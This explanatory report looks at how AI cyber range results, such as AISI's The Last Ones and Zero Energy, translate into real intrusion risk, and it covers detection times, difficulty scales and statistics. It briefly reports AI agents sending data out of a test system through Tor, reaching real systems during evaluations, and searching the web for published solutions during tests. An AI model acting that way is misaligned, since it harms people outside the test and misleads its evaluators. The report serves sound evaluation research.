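# Estimating real-world intrusion risk from AI cyber range results: detection, dwell time and difficulty

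## What has to be estimated, and from what evidence?

A cyber range is a simulated network of machines for practising or testing attacks. Ranges have long been used mostly to train security staff, but researchers have recently begun to run AI models on them to find out how far a model can get into a company network without human help. The strongest models now finish even hard ranges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range in every completed run. But most of the ranges in these tests have no security team to detect and remove the attacker, so a model's success rate on a range is not its probability of success against a real organisation. The problem is how to estimate that probability from the range results.

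### An ordinary intrusion

The criminal gang Rhysida attacked the British Library in October 2023, and the library's report, *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), gives many of the times to the minute. The first trace of an outsider that investigators found dates from 23:29 on 25 October, on a server that let contractors and IT staff work remotely. This was the foothold, an attacker's first working access to a machine inside the target network. The intruder was moving around the network three minutes later. The gang had most likely obtained a privileged user's login, and the server did not require a second proof of identity.

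The Library's monitoring system automatically blocked the activity at 00:21, and the IT security manager received an alert at 01:15. An alert is a warning from a security tool that a person or program must still assess and act on. The manager extended the block, ran a vulnerability scan that found nothing, and monitored the activity log, which showed no further activity. At 07:00 the case went to the infrastructure team, who studied the logs, saw nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account later that day.

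At 01:30 on Saturday 28 October, 440GB of data left the Library. Its internet provider found the spike in traffic only afterwards. Staff realised something was badly wrong at 07:35, when a member of the technology team could not get onto the network. The gang copied about 600GB in all and encrypted or destroyed many of the Library's servers.

The case supplies most of the vocabulary. The time to objective runs from the foothold to the attacker's goal, such as control of the network or theft of data; here it was about 50 hours, if the large transfer counts as the goal. The detection time runs from the foothold until the defenders recognise the intrusion, and here it was about 56 hours. The response time, from recognising an intrusion to removing the attacker, no longer mattered. So the gang won by roughly six hours, even though a warning had reached a responsible person less than two hours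 after the first trace. (The Library suspects that the gang may have got in somewhat earlier. That would lengthen both times equally and leave the gap at six hours.)

Breach reports usually give a cruder figure, the dwell time, which is the number of days from compromise to discovery, however the breach was discovered. One widely quoted median is 14 days. At the Library, the damage itself revealed the intrusion, but a dwell time of two or three days would look in a table like quick detection by the defenders.

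*CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement* (2025), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a better-equipped victim, a large federal agency. It had a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts and responds to them. It also had endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each machine that records activity, raises alerts and can block activity or isolate the machine. Intruders got in on 11 July 2024 through a flaw that had become public 11 days before. By 14 July they were also running tools on a web server that had no EDR. On 15 July the EDR flagged one of their tools on the server they had entered first, but nobody saw the alert. On 24 July the intruders used the same flaw to break into another server from outside, and they also reached a database server. On 31 July the EDR flagged a suspicious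 file on the database server. This time the SOC noticed and isolated the machine, and by the next day the agency was using its EDR to contain the intrusion.

So detection took 20 days and containment took about a day. If someone had read the first alert, the same software would have cut detection to four days. CISA lists no theft or destruction among the intruders' actions, so the published record suggests the defenders stopped them before they reached their goal, though nobody knows what that goal was.

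Security staff break intrusions like these into stages, usually using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions by purpose. An attacker scouts the target (reconnaissance), gets a foothold (initial access), sets up a way to return (persistence), gains more rights on a machine (privilege escalation), collects passwords (credential access), maps the surrounding network (discovery) and moves from machine to machine (lateral movement). Meanwhile, the attacker keeps a channel open to computers outside (command and control). The last stage is theft (exfiltration) or damage (impact). The stages don't always follow this order. At the federal agency, for example, the second break-in from outside came 13 days after the first. Any stage can raise an alert, even when the attempt fails, so an attacker that works by trying many things risks raising more alerts.

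### How a test run works

The attacker in an AI test is an agent, meaning an AI model run in a loop with tools so that it can issue commands and act on the results. The simplest test is a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained hacking puzzle that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. CTFs are easy to grade because a program can match the string, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) points out that the bare result is only solved or unsolved. The typical CTF is also small, with at most a handful of machines that can all reach each other and few false trails. On a good cyber range, firewalls separate the machines and the operating systems vary. The agent has to explore, back out of dead ends and use what it found in one part of the network in another.

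AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack's 32 steps, which are grouped into 9 milestones and end with the theft of data from a protected internal database. The agent gets a standard kit of hacking tools and several independent runs, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Evaluators report the average number of steps completed and the share of runs that reached the final objective, called the range success rate. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs and averaging 22 steps.

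Ten runs give only an imprecise estimate of a success rate. Three successes in ten, for example, give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. Rates from different tests also may not be comparable. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports a rate of 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that rate covers a set of range challenges rather than repeated runs against one network.

The agent on The Last Ones starts with access to the network. AISI also notes that the range has no active defenders and that the model is not penalized for actions that would trigger alerts. The test has no equivalent of the automatic block at 00:21 or the manager who got the alert at 01:15.

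### The probability that matters

The quantity to estimate is the probability that an attacker using a given model, against a given class of organisation and from a given starting point, reaches the objective before the defenders evict it. Write O for the time to objective, D for the detection time and R for the response time, and count O as infinite if the attacker never gets there. Then

P = Pr(O < D + R).

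All three are random quantities that depend on the model, the organisation and the starting point. On a range with no defenders, D is infinite, and the formula reduces to the chance that the agent reaches its objective within its token budget, which is the range success rate. That rate is a ceiling on P only for the same network and an attacker who behaves in the same way. A real company's preventive controls may be stronger or weaker than the range's, and an attacker who expects to be monitored may work more slowly, which raises O.

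A hazard rate is one way to describe D. It is the chance, per unit of time or per action, that the defenders detect an attacker they have not yet detected. If that chance were a steady 1% an hour (an invented figure), an attacker who needed 20 hours would have about an 82% chance of staying undetected throughout.

The attacker's starting point needs to be stated with every estimate, because it can change the answer more than the choice of model does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker gets a foothold in one company out of ten, and from a foothold reaches the objective 30% of the time. The chance of reaching the objective is then 30% for an attacker who starts inside and 3% for one who starts outside. Both figures are correct, and either could appear in a headline. Range results like those AISI published for The Last Ones help estimate the chance of success from a foothold,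 which is the 30% in this example.

Harm depends on more than P. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compute expected yearly damage from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. If 200 groups each make 10 attempts a year with a 2% chance of success, and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $40 million a year. A model that doubles the chance to 4%, but that only 50 groups can get or afford, has a higher P but halves the expected harm to $20 million.

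How many attackers adopt a tool is a separate empirical question, and capability tests have predicted it poorly before. Language models could write convincing phishing emails by the end of 2022, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, found no notable rise in the FBI's count of reported phishing for 2023. They suspect that writing emails was not what limited phishing, though they acknowledge that adoption may be slow.

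Another quantity to estimate is uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach from using AI. A human gang reached its objective at the British Library. If the gang's chance of success without AI was 50% and an agent's would have been 60%, then P for the agent is 60% and the uplift in success is 10 percentage points. Range results usually don't include uplift.

### What it would mean to get the number right

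The natural way to test a method that converts a range result into a value of P is to check its calibration, an idea that comes from weather forecasting. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines a forecaster as well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time in the long run. For intrusions, this would mean collecting all the attacks to which the method assigned about 30% and checking whether about 30% of them reached their objective before eviction. A single attack's outcome is almost no evidence either way. Calibration is also not sufficient, because a method that assigned every organisation the overall average would be well calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which organisations are in danger.

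Nobody can run this check for AI attackers yet. Confirming a 30% forecast to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 attempts with known outcomes, and confirming a 2% forecast to within one point takes about 750. The attempts must all involve the same model and the same class of organisation, and they must include failures. But nobody records an attempt in which the agent gets stuck and leaves without raising an alert, or a theft that the victim never discovers. Even when a victim does investigate, the logs may not show whether a person or an agent issued the commands.

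The models also change faster than such a sample could accumulate. In AISI's testing, a later version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range that the earlier version had failed to finish. A year of real attacks would involve many models, most of them already out of date.

### Evidence that could connect range and world

What researchers can do is estimate the parts of P separately, from sources that each cover some of it.

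Measuring task difficulty in hours of human work could put ranges and real intrusions on one scale. The usual measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. AISI also uses a stricter version with an 80% success rate. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Task difficulty provides evidence about O but not about D.

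Breach statistics record how long real intruders went undetected at many organisations. Nearly all of those intruders were human, and the figures exclude intruders who were never found.

A red-team exercise is an authorised attack on an organisation's live network, usually carried out without warning its defenders. Unlike breach statistics, it provides a known starting time and a record of failed attempts.

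In a defended range, evaluators can run the same agent many times against the same defences and record every alert. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that evaluation has to move towards such ranges because agents now solve passive tests too easily. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a set of capture-the-flag challenges that most human participants working with 2025 chatbots had failed to solve, and it solved each in under an hour. They also warn that tests with active defenders cost far more to build and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

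Real intrusions by AI agents can show what working defences detect. Few cases have been documented so far, and one comes from a test with open internet access. AISI learned of it when its own security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through the Tor anonymity network.

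## What do cyber range tests show, and what do the ranges leave out?

Much of the public evidence on how far an agent can get through a company network without help comes from two AISI ranges. AISI built The Last Ones with weaknesses for the agent to find, and built Zero Energy to be secure. It published the Zero Energy results in December 2026.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnets, which are sections of a network with limited traffic between them. Experts placed the vulnerabilities in AISI's ranges of this generation and arranged them in a chain. The agent has to steal passwords, exploit flaws in software, take programs apart to see how they work, and move from machine to machine until it can copy the data.

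The evaluators count how many of the 32 steps a model completes, so they can compare models that never finish. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April 2026, while the next best model in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the count measures progress along one route and is a poor guide to harm. The evaluators would record a run that stopped at step 22 as a failure, but a criminal who got that far in a real attack might already control enough machines to encrypt them and demand a ransom.

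Within months, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. The later version of Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

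AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

The planted route also limits the conclusion because real attackers have no guarantee that a way through exists. In a range, the designers guarantee one, so an agent that keeps looking has a fair chance of finding it.

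### Zero Energy

AISI's next tests did not guarantee that a route existed. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model can find its own path through a company network that has been through a security design review and has no planted route.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has three separate installations of Active Directory (Microsoft software that manages accounts and permissions on many company networks), one each for corporate use, systems management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts, the machines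 sign or encrypt internal traffic, and automated endpoint protection runs on the network.

The agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no login. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it this objective and no other guidance.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That is roughly a third of the median time. The spread matters for the time to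 objective, O, because a defender who is fast enough to stop a typical run may still be too slow to stop the fastest.

Some news coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it, so it doesn't compare AI with human attackers.

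How the models succeeded matters at least as much as how often they did. According to Zorz, they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The models had to do original research on Zero Energy, whereas an agent can get far on a range like The Last Ones by recognising known weaknesses. The Zero Energy result is therefore much better evidence about networks whose owners have already fixed the obvious problems.

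### Which way does each difference push the result?

The table lists the main differences between the two ranges and a real company, and their likely effects on the success rate compared with a real attack that starts from a foothold. The direction of each effect is a judgement, since nobody has measured most of them separately.

| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on the success rate |
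|---|---|
| No team investigates alerts or removes the attacker | Raises it |
| The agent pays no penalty for setting off alerts | Raises it |
| Some Windows protections were off (Zero Energy) | Raises it |
| Software updates were at least two months old (Zero Energy) | Raises it, compared with organisations that update quickly |
| A router error gave access to internal systems (Zero Energy) | Raises it for an attacker outside; matters less for one with a foothold |
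| The models' safeguards were off (Zero Energy) | Raises it for users of the public model; no effect for an attacker who has an unrestricted one |
| No cloud systems, real users or old equipment (Zero Energy) | Could go either way |
| No internet access (Zero Energy) | Probably lowers it |
| Limits on tokens and simple tooling | Lowers it |
| One agent, with no human guiding it | Lowers it |

The largest gap is the lack of a security team. Zero Energy's endpoint protection could act automatically, but the range had no SOC and no person or AI responding to incidents. An agent could therefore keep retrying failed actions for hours without anyone stepping in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each noisy action has a 0.1% chance of leading a defender to step in. An agent that needs 100 such actions has a 90% chance of finishing without a defender stepping in, and an agent that needs 1,000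 has a 37% chance. On a range without defenders, evaluators would score both agents as successful.

The lack of any penalty also affects how the agent behaves. If told to avoid detection, the same model might need more time, or it might be bad at stealth. The success rates on The Last Ones and Zero Energy don't show which would happen, so tests with working defences are better evidence.

Zero Energy was also less hardened than its designers would have liked. Zorz reports that AISI turned off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly on a range that runs virtual machines inside other virtual machines. One of these was Credential Guard, which shields stored passwords from an intruder who has taken over a machine. The systems also had only the software updates available before September 2026, while AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A company that installs updates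 within days would have closed some holes that the range left open. Many companies are slower, and compared with their systems, the range's old updates may not have given the model much of an advantage.

#### The router error

AISI intended the agent to start outside the company and break in through its external machines. But an error in the range's router let the agent make its connections look as if they came from inside the network. It could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into an external machine, though it still had no login. Thesis9 reports that AISI treats the test as effectively starting with the network already compromised.

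The 12 successes therefore help estimate how often an attacker who is already inside the network, or close to it, would succeed. They give little information about how often GPT-6.2 Astra could get in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and one with a foothold inside it.

The router error weakens the claim that the models defeated the network as designed, but an attack that exploits an accidental mistake is realistic. AISI spent five months on this network and had experts review its security design, but still left a mistake that helped an attacker. Real companies make such mistakes too, usually with less review.

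#### Who has the unrestricted model?

AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which is the right way to find out what a model can do, but most people can't get that version. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and keeps a more permissive version for approved security users. An ordinary criminal with a subscription would presumably run into refusals that the agent on Zero Energy did not.

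The safeguards don't stop an attacker who steals the model, gets around the restrictions, or uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in AISI's internal cyber evaluations. AISI later found a narrower gap, but warned that it can't be used to predict whether open models will match the jumps that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, attackers held back by the safeguards could reach the unrestricted success rates within months by switching to an open model.

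#### A company with no staff

Zero Energy runs entirely on the fictional company's own machines. AISI calls this unusual, because most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no outdated equipment. Thesis9 notes that the small size gives the attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

The ranges also leave out staff, who can help or hinder an attacker. Real employees reuse passwords, open malicious attachments and leave powerful accounts logged in, but they also notice when something is wrong, as they did at the British Library.

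There is some evidence that the messiness of real networks helps agents on balance. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, which didn't require the kind of original research the models did on Zero Energy. But these cases are a biased sample, because they include only the times an agent found a weak system somewhere on the internet. An attacker who wants to break into one particular company may not find such a weakness there.

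#### Why the internet was off

After the Tor incident in August 2026, AISI removed internet access from its tests. An agent with internet access can attack people who never agreed to take part in a test, and its operators may find out only afterwards. The agent had no internet access on Zero Energy.

Cutting the range off from the internet as a precaution makes the test less realistic. A human attacker who meets an unfamiliar product can look up its manual, download published attack code, or search for passwords leaked in earlier breaches. An agent in a closed range has only what it learned in training and the tools it was given, so it probably succeeds less often, or more slowly, than it would with internet access.

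The closed range also removes some chances to detect the attacker. A real intruder has to communicate with machines outside the network and, if the goal is theft, move the data out, and defenders can watch for both. The agent on Zero Energy only had to recover one password hash and never had to get anything past a monitored internet connection.

#### Budgets and numbers of attackers

Token limits, by contrast, can make models look less capable than they are. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but Thesis9 reports AISI's view that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Zorz adds that better tooling and a human steering the agent would probably help too. AISI did not measure how much the models would help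 a human attacker.

A real attacker could also run many agents. If each has an independent 30% chance, at least one of ten will succeed 97% of the time. On a range this calculation is reasonable, because every run begins with a fresh copy of the network. Against a single company it is too generous, since the first failed attempt may lead the defenders to change passwords and watch more closely, which hurts the other nine. An attacker who doesn't care which company falls can avoid the problem by sending each agent to a different one. (Agents that attack together and share what they find are another matter, and neither range tested them.)

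### A floor, or an overstatement?

AISI calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted by Thesis9. The models achieved it with one agent, no internet access and limited effort to draw out their full abilities, so they can probably do more. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC treats the progress of frontier models as changing the risk calculation for all organisations.

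The opposite reading is that the tests overstate the danger, because nobody was defending the ranges. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overhyped?* describes a related argument from sceptics of Mythos Preview, that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks but GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. Martin likewise wrote in late September 2026 that cyberattacks had not yet risen on a scale comparable to the record rate of software fixes.

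The lack of a visible wave of attacks is real evidence, but it also depends on how many criminals have adopted the models. Martin was also writing before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if there were few attacks in September, each attack in December could have a high chance of success.

The "floor" and "overstatement" readings can both be true of the same 12 runs because they concern different quantities. "Floor" means that the models are capable of at least this much on this network when no one opposes them. The token limit, the simple tooling and the lack of internet access or a human partner support this reading. "Overstatement" means that the results overstate P, the probability of reaching the objective before eviction. This reading is supported by the absence of a security team, the lack of any penalty for triggering alerts and the disabled Windows protections.

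A range result can be a floor on an agent's capability, but not on P. An agent that succeeds in 100% of its attempts on an undefended range could succeed less often against a defended company. A better agent or a bigger budget couldn't raise the 100%, but it could shorten the attack or make it work on harder networks, and either would raise P.

Which reading is closer to the truth about P depends mostly on the organisation. Detection took 20 days at the federal agency that CISA described. For an attack that takes 15 hours, a network like that is not very different from one with no defenders, so leaving defenders out may make the range result only slightly too high. At a company whose staff read every serious alert within minutes, the result could be far too high.

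### Few runs, and one network

The published rates would be uncertain even without these differences. Mythos Preview first succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. The intervals for those rates, about 7% to 65% and about 26% to 88%, overlap so much that the apparent doubling is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of three or more would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

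Twelve successes in 12 runs are more informative. If the runs are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect record is *p*¹², which equals 5% when *p* is about 78%. A lower true rate would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time, so 78% is the one-sided 95% lower bound. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs give a bound of 76%. An infrastructure fault ended its twelfth run early, and counting that run as a failure would lower the bound to 66%.

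But these bounds apply only to more runs on Zero Energy, with the same settings and the same router error. They don't show how the rate would vary from one network to another. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra could average a 50% success rate across company networks by having a 50% chance against each one, or by always succeeding against half of them and never against the rest. The probability of 12 successes in 12 runs on one randomly chosen network would be 1 in 4,096 in the first case and 1 in 2 in the second.

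On Zero Energy, the two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its completed runs. The outcome seems to have depended much more on the match between the model and the network than on luck within a run. If that is typical, a thirteenth run on the same range would add almost no information.

The general point can be put as a formula. If evaluators test an agent on *m* networks chosen at random, with *n* runs on each, the variance of their estimate of its average success rate is

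σ²/*m* + *w*/(*mn*),

where σ² is the variance in success rates between networks and *w* is the average variance of a single run on a given network. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose success rates average 50% across networks, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Ten runs on one network then leave a standard error of 33 points, and a thousand runs on the same network still leave 30. One run on each of ten networks brings it down to 16.

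If we count networks instead of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's record on Zero Energy is one success out of one. The same calculation that gave 78% for 12 runs gives a lower bound of 5% for the share of networks the model can break. Even this is generous, because it assumes that AISI picked Zero Energy at random from the world's company networks, when AISI designed it to be difficult. Its difficulty is a reason to expect success on many weaker networks, but that expectation can't come from counting runs.

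Results from another tester suggest that the variation is large. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol on CyScenarioBench, a set of tests that each require a complete attack from planning to finish. Based on Zero Energy alone, the expected rates would have been close to 100% and 0%. The tests also differ in their tools and scoring, so the networks don't explain all of the discrepancy, but a model with a perfect score on one range can clearly do much worse on another.

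Averaging over more ranges would help only if someone knew how the ranges compare with each other and with real companies. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but, Thesis9 notes, admits that it can't quantify the difference precisely. Difficulty labels are not reliable either. On FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the tasks marked medium and 39% of those marked hard.

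## How is the difficulty of a hacking test measured, and does the scale carry over to real networks?

A result from one range would be far more useful if evaluators could measure the difficulty of ranges and company networks on the same scale. They could base that scale on expert judgement, the results of human competitions, the hours an expert would need, or the cost of a successful run. All four measures work best on small, self-contained tasks.

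### Four ways to grade a task

The simplest scale sorts tasks by the level of expertise needed to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks in four tiers. Eighteen suit a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in security, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 call for an expert with more than ten. Tiers are easy to explain, but the difference in difficulty between neighbouring tiers isn't fixed, and the top tier has no upper limit.

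The security firm Irregular has tried to make expert judgement more consistent. Its *Introducing SOLVE* describes a method in which an assessor separately scores how hard it is to read the code, find the flaw and build a working attack, and how much specialist knowledge the task needs. A formula combines these scores into a number from 0 to 10 that stays close to the score of the hardest part. Irregular tested the method on 16 challenges from a 2023 Australian competition with 2,073 registered teams. The combined scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it (both on logarithmic scales). Each of these two competition results accounted for 88% of the variation in the other, so a judge could hardly have done much better.

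Experts can therefore predict fairly well which puzzles other people will find hard. But the assessor has to know the solution before scoring the task, which rules the method out for Zero Energy, where AISI planted no attack route, and for almost every real company.

Competitions provide a second scale, the first-solve time, which runs from the release of a challenge to the first correct answer from any team. Cybench, a widely used set of CTF challenges, grades its tasks this way, and its hardest took 25 hours. These times are measured, but they reflect only the fastest team, whose members may have worked in parallel. Irregular adds that they can also depend on which challenges teams attempt first and which time zones they are in, and can include time spent waiting for a program to finish. Some competitions also attract stronger teams than others.

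Measuring difficulty in expert hours avoids some of these problems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI has few human timings for those six.

Measuring difficulty by cost in tokens or dollars requires no human input, but the result depends on the model as much as on the task. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $0.28 on the same tasks, so the 45-fold difference can't reflect difficulty. Cost is more useful for estimating how many attempts an attacker can afford.

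### From expert hours to a time horizon

The time-horizon method turns expert hours into a single figure for each model. The research nonprofit METR developed it for software engineering, and Peters, in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), applied it to hacking. The evaluator assigns each task a human time *t*, runs the model on all the tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

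p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp[*b*(ln *t* − ln *h*)])

Here p(*t*) is the probability that the model solves a task of length *t*, and *b* sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The curve uses the logarithm of time so that going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.

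AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's suite. If *b* is 1, a value invented for this example, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), and the 50% horizon, *h*, is four times the 80% horizon, or 64 minutes. The predicted success rate is then about 5% for a task of 20 hours, the length AISI estimates for The Last Ones.

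The prediction depends heavily on *b*. The same 16-minute result implies a 32% chance of success on a 20-hour task if *b* is 0.5, but less than 0.1% if *b* is 2. All three curves give the same value at 16 minutes, so only results from long tasks can distinguish between them. AISI acknowledges that its tasks are too short to determine how sharply the reliability of its strongest models would fall on longer ones.

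To estimate the doubling time, researchers take the models that were the best available when they came out, plot the base-2 logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, and fit a straight line. If the line rises by *s* doublings a month, the doubling time is 1/*s* months. Suppose three successive models, released in months 0, 6 and 15, have horizons of 15, 40 and 120 minutes. The fitted line rises by about 0.2 doublings a month, so the doubling time is about five months. If the trend held, the horizon would reach 20 hours about 17 months after the third release.

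#### The estimates so far

Peters used five sets of tasks, ranging from single commands that take under a second to a 25-hour CTF. The 50% horizon, the human time needed for tasks that a model completes half the time, doubled about every five months by Peters's estimate and was six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. METR had found a horizon of about an hour for software engineering. Much of that tenfold gap may come from how the two projects measured human time. Peters based many of the human times on first-solve times from elite teams, whereas METR timed professional developers. A task that takes the best team in a competition six minutes might take an ordinary professional an hour.

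Two newer estimates use more human timings. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study involving 291 tasks and ten security professionals. Lyptus found that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

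When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's token budget to ten million and changed nothing else, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress on Lyptus's trend. A time horizon is therefore almost impossible to interpret without knowing the token budget.

The latest published trend appears to be AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months at 80% reliability, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Leaving out any one model still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But by the time AISI published the new estimate, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

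### When models solve everything

Horizon estimates become unreliable when a model stops failing. If a model solves every task, a larger *h* always fits the data better, so there is no best estimate. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

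If the six long tasks were a random sample of tasks of that length, a model that solved all of them could still have a true success rate as low as 61% (the one-sided 95% bound). GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73 million tokens on Zero Energy, about 30 times AISI's limit for the narrow tasks. We probably can't learn much about the limits of such a model's ability from a suite with a 12-hour maximum.

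The same thing has quickly happened to capture-the-flag tasks in general. AISI reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level a year later. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that recent models have mostly saturated its single-task tests, including those rated hard. Scores on a saturated test are too close to the maximum to separate good models from better ones.

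Some of the rise may come from leaked answers. Peters thought it nearly certain that the models' training data included many of the public tasks. He also caught models searching the web for published solutions several times before he restricted their network access. Leaked answers can't account for all of the rise, because models have also improved on private tests.

#### The RAND re-test

Sperisen and colleagues at the research institute RAND measured how fast a difficulty rating can go out of date. In their original study, novices and more technical participants had eight hours and access to the leading chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the study found no statistically significant benefit from AI help. Grading by human success would have placed these challenges near the top of the difficulty scale.

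Sperisen and colleagues then re-tested the challenges with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Each solution took less than an hour, and together they cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in mostly when a process hung. If difficulty were graded by cost, the same tasks would rank near the bottom of the scale.

The models had improved between the two studies, but the set-up had changed too. A person using a chatbot has to understand its advice, type the commands and report back what happened, while an agent does all of this itself, so the human participants may have been the bottleneck. One model also used progress that a different model had left on the target system. That would make the later run look cheaper and faster than a fresh start, though real attackers can also benefit from a break-in that nobody cleaned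 up.

A finding that a task is too hard for a novice with AI help applies only to the AI tool tested, at the time of the test. An intrusion risk assessment that relied on the 2025 result would have been badly wrong within a year.

### Do the labels predict what a model can do?

A good difficulty scale should at least put tasks in the right order, so that a model solves fewer of them as the rating rises. The challenges in Irregular's *FrontierCyber* make it possible to check this. Their targets include databases, browsers and phones, and the designers plant no flaws in them. Before any model runs, they rate each challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite, based on features such as how readable the code is, how much scrutiny it has already had, what access the attacker starts with and how many steps an attack would probably need.

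Irregular ran two OpenAI models on 226 of these challenges and on two other sets of tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

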